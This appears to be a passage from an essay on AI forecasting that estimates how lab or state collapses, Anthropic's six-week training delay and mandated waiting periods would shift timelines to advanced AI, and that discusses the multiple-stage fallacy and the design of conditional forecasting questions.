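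Labs do not share most of their results, so the gap between the leader and the next lab may be a better guide to the delay than total effort. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If the leader disappears, the second lab should reach the same point a few months later than the leader would have, or sooner if it hires some of the leader's staff. Both methods suggest that losing one lab would delay AI progress by months.

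A collapse can also change who controls the technology. A trained model is a set of files that someone can copy in hours, and unpaid staff have a reason to sell it. The United States faced a similar danger in 1991 and passed the Nunn–Lugar Act, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. No comparable programme exists for the models of a failing lab or state, and a forecast limited to milestone dates will miss this risk.

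### Anthropic's six-week delay

Labs can also stop work on purpose, and a recent case shows that a partial stop may matter little. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a company in such a close race.

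Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of the delay. The median estimate was that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is about a twentieth as long as the delay because Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models and use them in the larger one later.

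Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was describing the harm to Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland was describing the date when someone first builds dangerous AI. A six-week delay could make a company lose its lead without changing that date much.

Lifland also modelled waiting periods between when a new model is ready and when a lab may use it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. If that continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Periods of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A rule that slows research at every step therefore delays automation much more than a longer interruption to one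 training run.

These are medians from wide distributions, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown and thinks Anthropic's measures fall short. Nobody has measured the real effect. Still, the estimates suggest that milder upsets, such as a boardroom fight or lawsuit that interrupts one training run while the researchers stay and keep working, would probably shift a forecast of AI progress by days or weeks. The five days without Sam Altman at OpenAI belong in this group. If the researchers scatter and lose their computers, the months estimated for a full collapse are a better guide.

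### Adding up the branches

The table below estimates the chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028. It uses 50%, the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range, as the chance if no state or lab collapses. The branch probabilities come from the hazards above, with the severe version of the shared shock. The other figures in the third column are guesses, informed by how much research a collapse might destroy within a year.

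| Branch during 2027 | Chance of branch | Chance of milestone in that branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody collapses | 86% | 50% | 43.0% |
| One or more labs collapse separately | 9% | 48% | 4.3% |
| A shock brings down all five labs | 3% | 20% | 0.6% |
| At least one state breaks down | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 48.7% |

Including political and financial collapse lowers the forecast by 1.3 percentage points, while the forecasters' range is 30 points wide. Even if the last three branches were twice as likely, the total would fall only to 47.4%. A one-year forecast can therefore reasonably leave these events out, as long as the forecaster has checked that their effect is small.

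Over a long period the effect is much larger, and forecasters risk counting it twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. They were asked what they thought would happen, so their 40% should already allow for wars and collapses. If the chance that a state breaks down first is 38%, and a breakdown would halve the chance of AGI, the 40% is a weighted average of 49% without a breakdown and 25% with one. A forecaster who mistook the 40% for the chance without a breakdown and then adjusted it for breakdowns would get 32%, which is too low. Before adjusting a published timeline, a reader should check whether it already allows for political upsets.

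Some branches may also raise the chance of the milestone. A government that fears a rival's collapse, or its own, could seize the labs and pool their chips. But if one side collapses, the other might lose its reason to hurry. Any single figure for "a state breaks down", such as the 40% in the table, averages over these possibilities.

### A forecast that multiplied ten obstacles

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders explicitly included political events in their AI forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which they entered in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the others went well, and multiplied the probabilities.

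| Necessary event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
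| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The first five probabilities cover technical and industrial steps, and they multiply to 1.1%. The last five multiply to 38%, the chance of avoiding every derailment. So the very low result comes almost entirely from the technical half. If the first five had multiplied to 50%, the same derailment risks would have cut the forecast to 19%, and the political half would have mattered a great deal.

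The derailment estimates are also useful on their own. A 30% chance of derailment by war over 20 years is a hazard of 1.8% a year, and the hazard for all five derailments together is 4.8% a year. Even this forecast does not estimate the chance that a government falls or a leading lab fails, except as a possible result of a war or depression.

Critics objected mainly to the multiplication. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and put his chance at 2%. Six 50% chances in a row do multiply to about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

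Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of the fallacy. Each stage's probability has to assume that all the earlier stages happened, and people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then. Someone who had seen Trump survive three stages that were expected to stop him would have had good reason to doubt the theory behind the other three. The mistake is in the probabilities people choose, not in multiplying them.

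One commenter illustrated this with a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance that the first bean is blue is one in three, but if it is, the rest are certain to be blue. The chance of drawing a hundred blue beans in a row is therefore also one in three, while multiplying one-third by itself a hundred times would give almost zero. The labs with a shared but unknown hazard are a milder example, since each lab's survival is evidence that the others will survive too.

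Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection and said that their probabilities were conditional. They assumed, for example, that a world on track for AGI would face more regulation and a higher risk of war. A critic replied that they had not adjusted their probabilities enough. Much of their war risk came from Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, but a world that had massively expanded chip production would depend on Taiwan much less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that their figure might be based too closely on the present distribution of factories.

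The critic also asked why the list included only bad surprises. A race between governments, a breakthrough made by an expensive early AGI or an investment boom could each put a world that was behind schedule back on track. Giving each of the three a 5% chance, with the original numbers unchanged, raises the result from 0.4% to about 14%. Giving each a 1% chance raises it to about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had not allocated probability to such scenarios and that doing so was "very reasonable". The critic admitted that a helpful shock would have to speed up progress more if the world is decades behind schedule, so 14% is probably too high on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's assumptions. But the exchange shows that listing only obstacles biases the forecast downward.

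The branching formula avoids some of these problems. It can include events that speed AI up, and it does not require every event to go well, because a world with a war or a failed lab can still reach the milestone. But people must still estimate probabilities for situations they have never seen. If Lifland and colleagues are anywhere near right about 2027, the software estimates from 2023 were much too low, and rearranging the branches would not have corrected them.

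### Questions that forecasters can answer

The hazard estimates in these calculations will improve only if forecasters answer clear questions about them, with a separate question for each kind of collapse. The table gives some possible wordings.

| Event | Question |
|---|---|
| Leader exit in China | Will someone other than Xi Jinping be general secretary of the Communist Party on 31 December 2030? |
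| Regime change in China | Will China's premier on 31 December 2030 be someone who is not a member of the Communist Party? |
| State breakdown in China | Before 2031, will forces opposed to the central government hold a provincial capital for 30 days in a row? |
| Regime change in the United States | On 1 February 2029, will anyone other than the certified winner of the 2028 election, or the winner's running mate, hold the powers of the president? |
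| A lab loses its independence | On 31 December 2028, will another company or a government hold more than half of Anthropic's voting shares? |

None of these questions is perfect. The second would miss a party that kept its name but abandoned its system of rule, and the fourth would miss a president who won an election and then removed the limits on the office. But all five pass the clairvoyance test, and comparing the answers is informative. For example, a forecaster who gives 30% to the first question and 25% to the second is implying that Xi's departure would almost always bring down the party, and may want to reconsider.

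Forecasters can then use conditional questions to estimate the effects of these events. METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would accelerate, and how it would affect society, if hypothetical events happened. The same format would work for collapses. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that AI reaches a given milestone by 2030 if OpenAI loses its independence in 2027, and the chance if it does not.

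The forecasts with and without a collapse also have to agree with the overall forecast. Suppose someone gives the milestone a 50% chance overall, the collapse a 5% chance, and the milestone a 20% chance if the collapse happens. The milestone's chance without a collapse must then be about 51.6%, because 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 51.6% ≈ 50%. Asking for all four numbers and checking them takes a minute and catches many mistakes.

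Conditional forecasts are harder to score because the condition has to come true first. If each condition has a 5% chance, about 19 in 20 forecasts will never be scored. Researchers can get more evidence by testing whether forecasters predicted what happened to a company's models after similar but more common events, such as a change of chief executive or the departure of several founders.

### Warning signs and how far to move

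A warning sign is useful only if it is more common before collapses than at other times, so the forecaster needs two frequencies. Suppose that large numbers of senior researchers leave in the year before 60% of lab collapses, and in 10% of other years. A lab with a 5% hazard that shows this sign then has a chance of collapse of

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

Three in four labs that show the warning sign will still exist a year later, as Thinking Machines Lab did after losing three founding members in a week. If a state has a 1% chance of breakdown, a sign that appears in 50% of cases before a breakdown and 5% of cases otherwise raises that chance to only 9%.

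Forecasters should choose the warning signs and write down the frequencies before a crisis, which the analysts who followed the Shah did not do. For a lab, good signs are how many months its cash will last, a large share sale that depends on one person, and a government deadline. For a state, the best signs concern the army, such as whether soldiers have recently refused orders. A forecaster without information about the army should stay close to the base rate.

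### Testing a plan by removing an actor

Policymakers often need a plan that will work more than they need a probability, and they can use the same branches to test one by removing one actor at a time and checking which parts of the plan still work. For example, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), one of the recent proposals for slowing AI, repeats a plan with three parts: evaluators who work inside the companies, democratic governments and industry that together control the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety.

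If Amodei left Anthropic or another company bought it, a new leader could drop the 14-day waiting period, because it is a voluntary experiment, whereas a waiting period set by law would survive. If a new American president lost interest, the law would again be the part most likely to last, while the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports evaluators across the industry, might lapse. If the Chinese government fell, there might be nobody in Beijing to answer the incident hotline that China and the United States agreed on in 2026. Amodei's main reason for not stopping altogether is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and whether that reason still held would depend on who took over.

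The AI Futures Project's preferred plan depends much more on the American and Chinese governments both lasting. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China allows, so the two governments must reach a deal. The plan's supporters could decide in advance whom to call and what to offer if either government changes hands.
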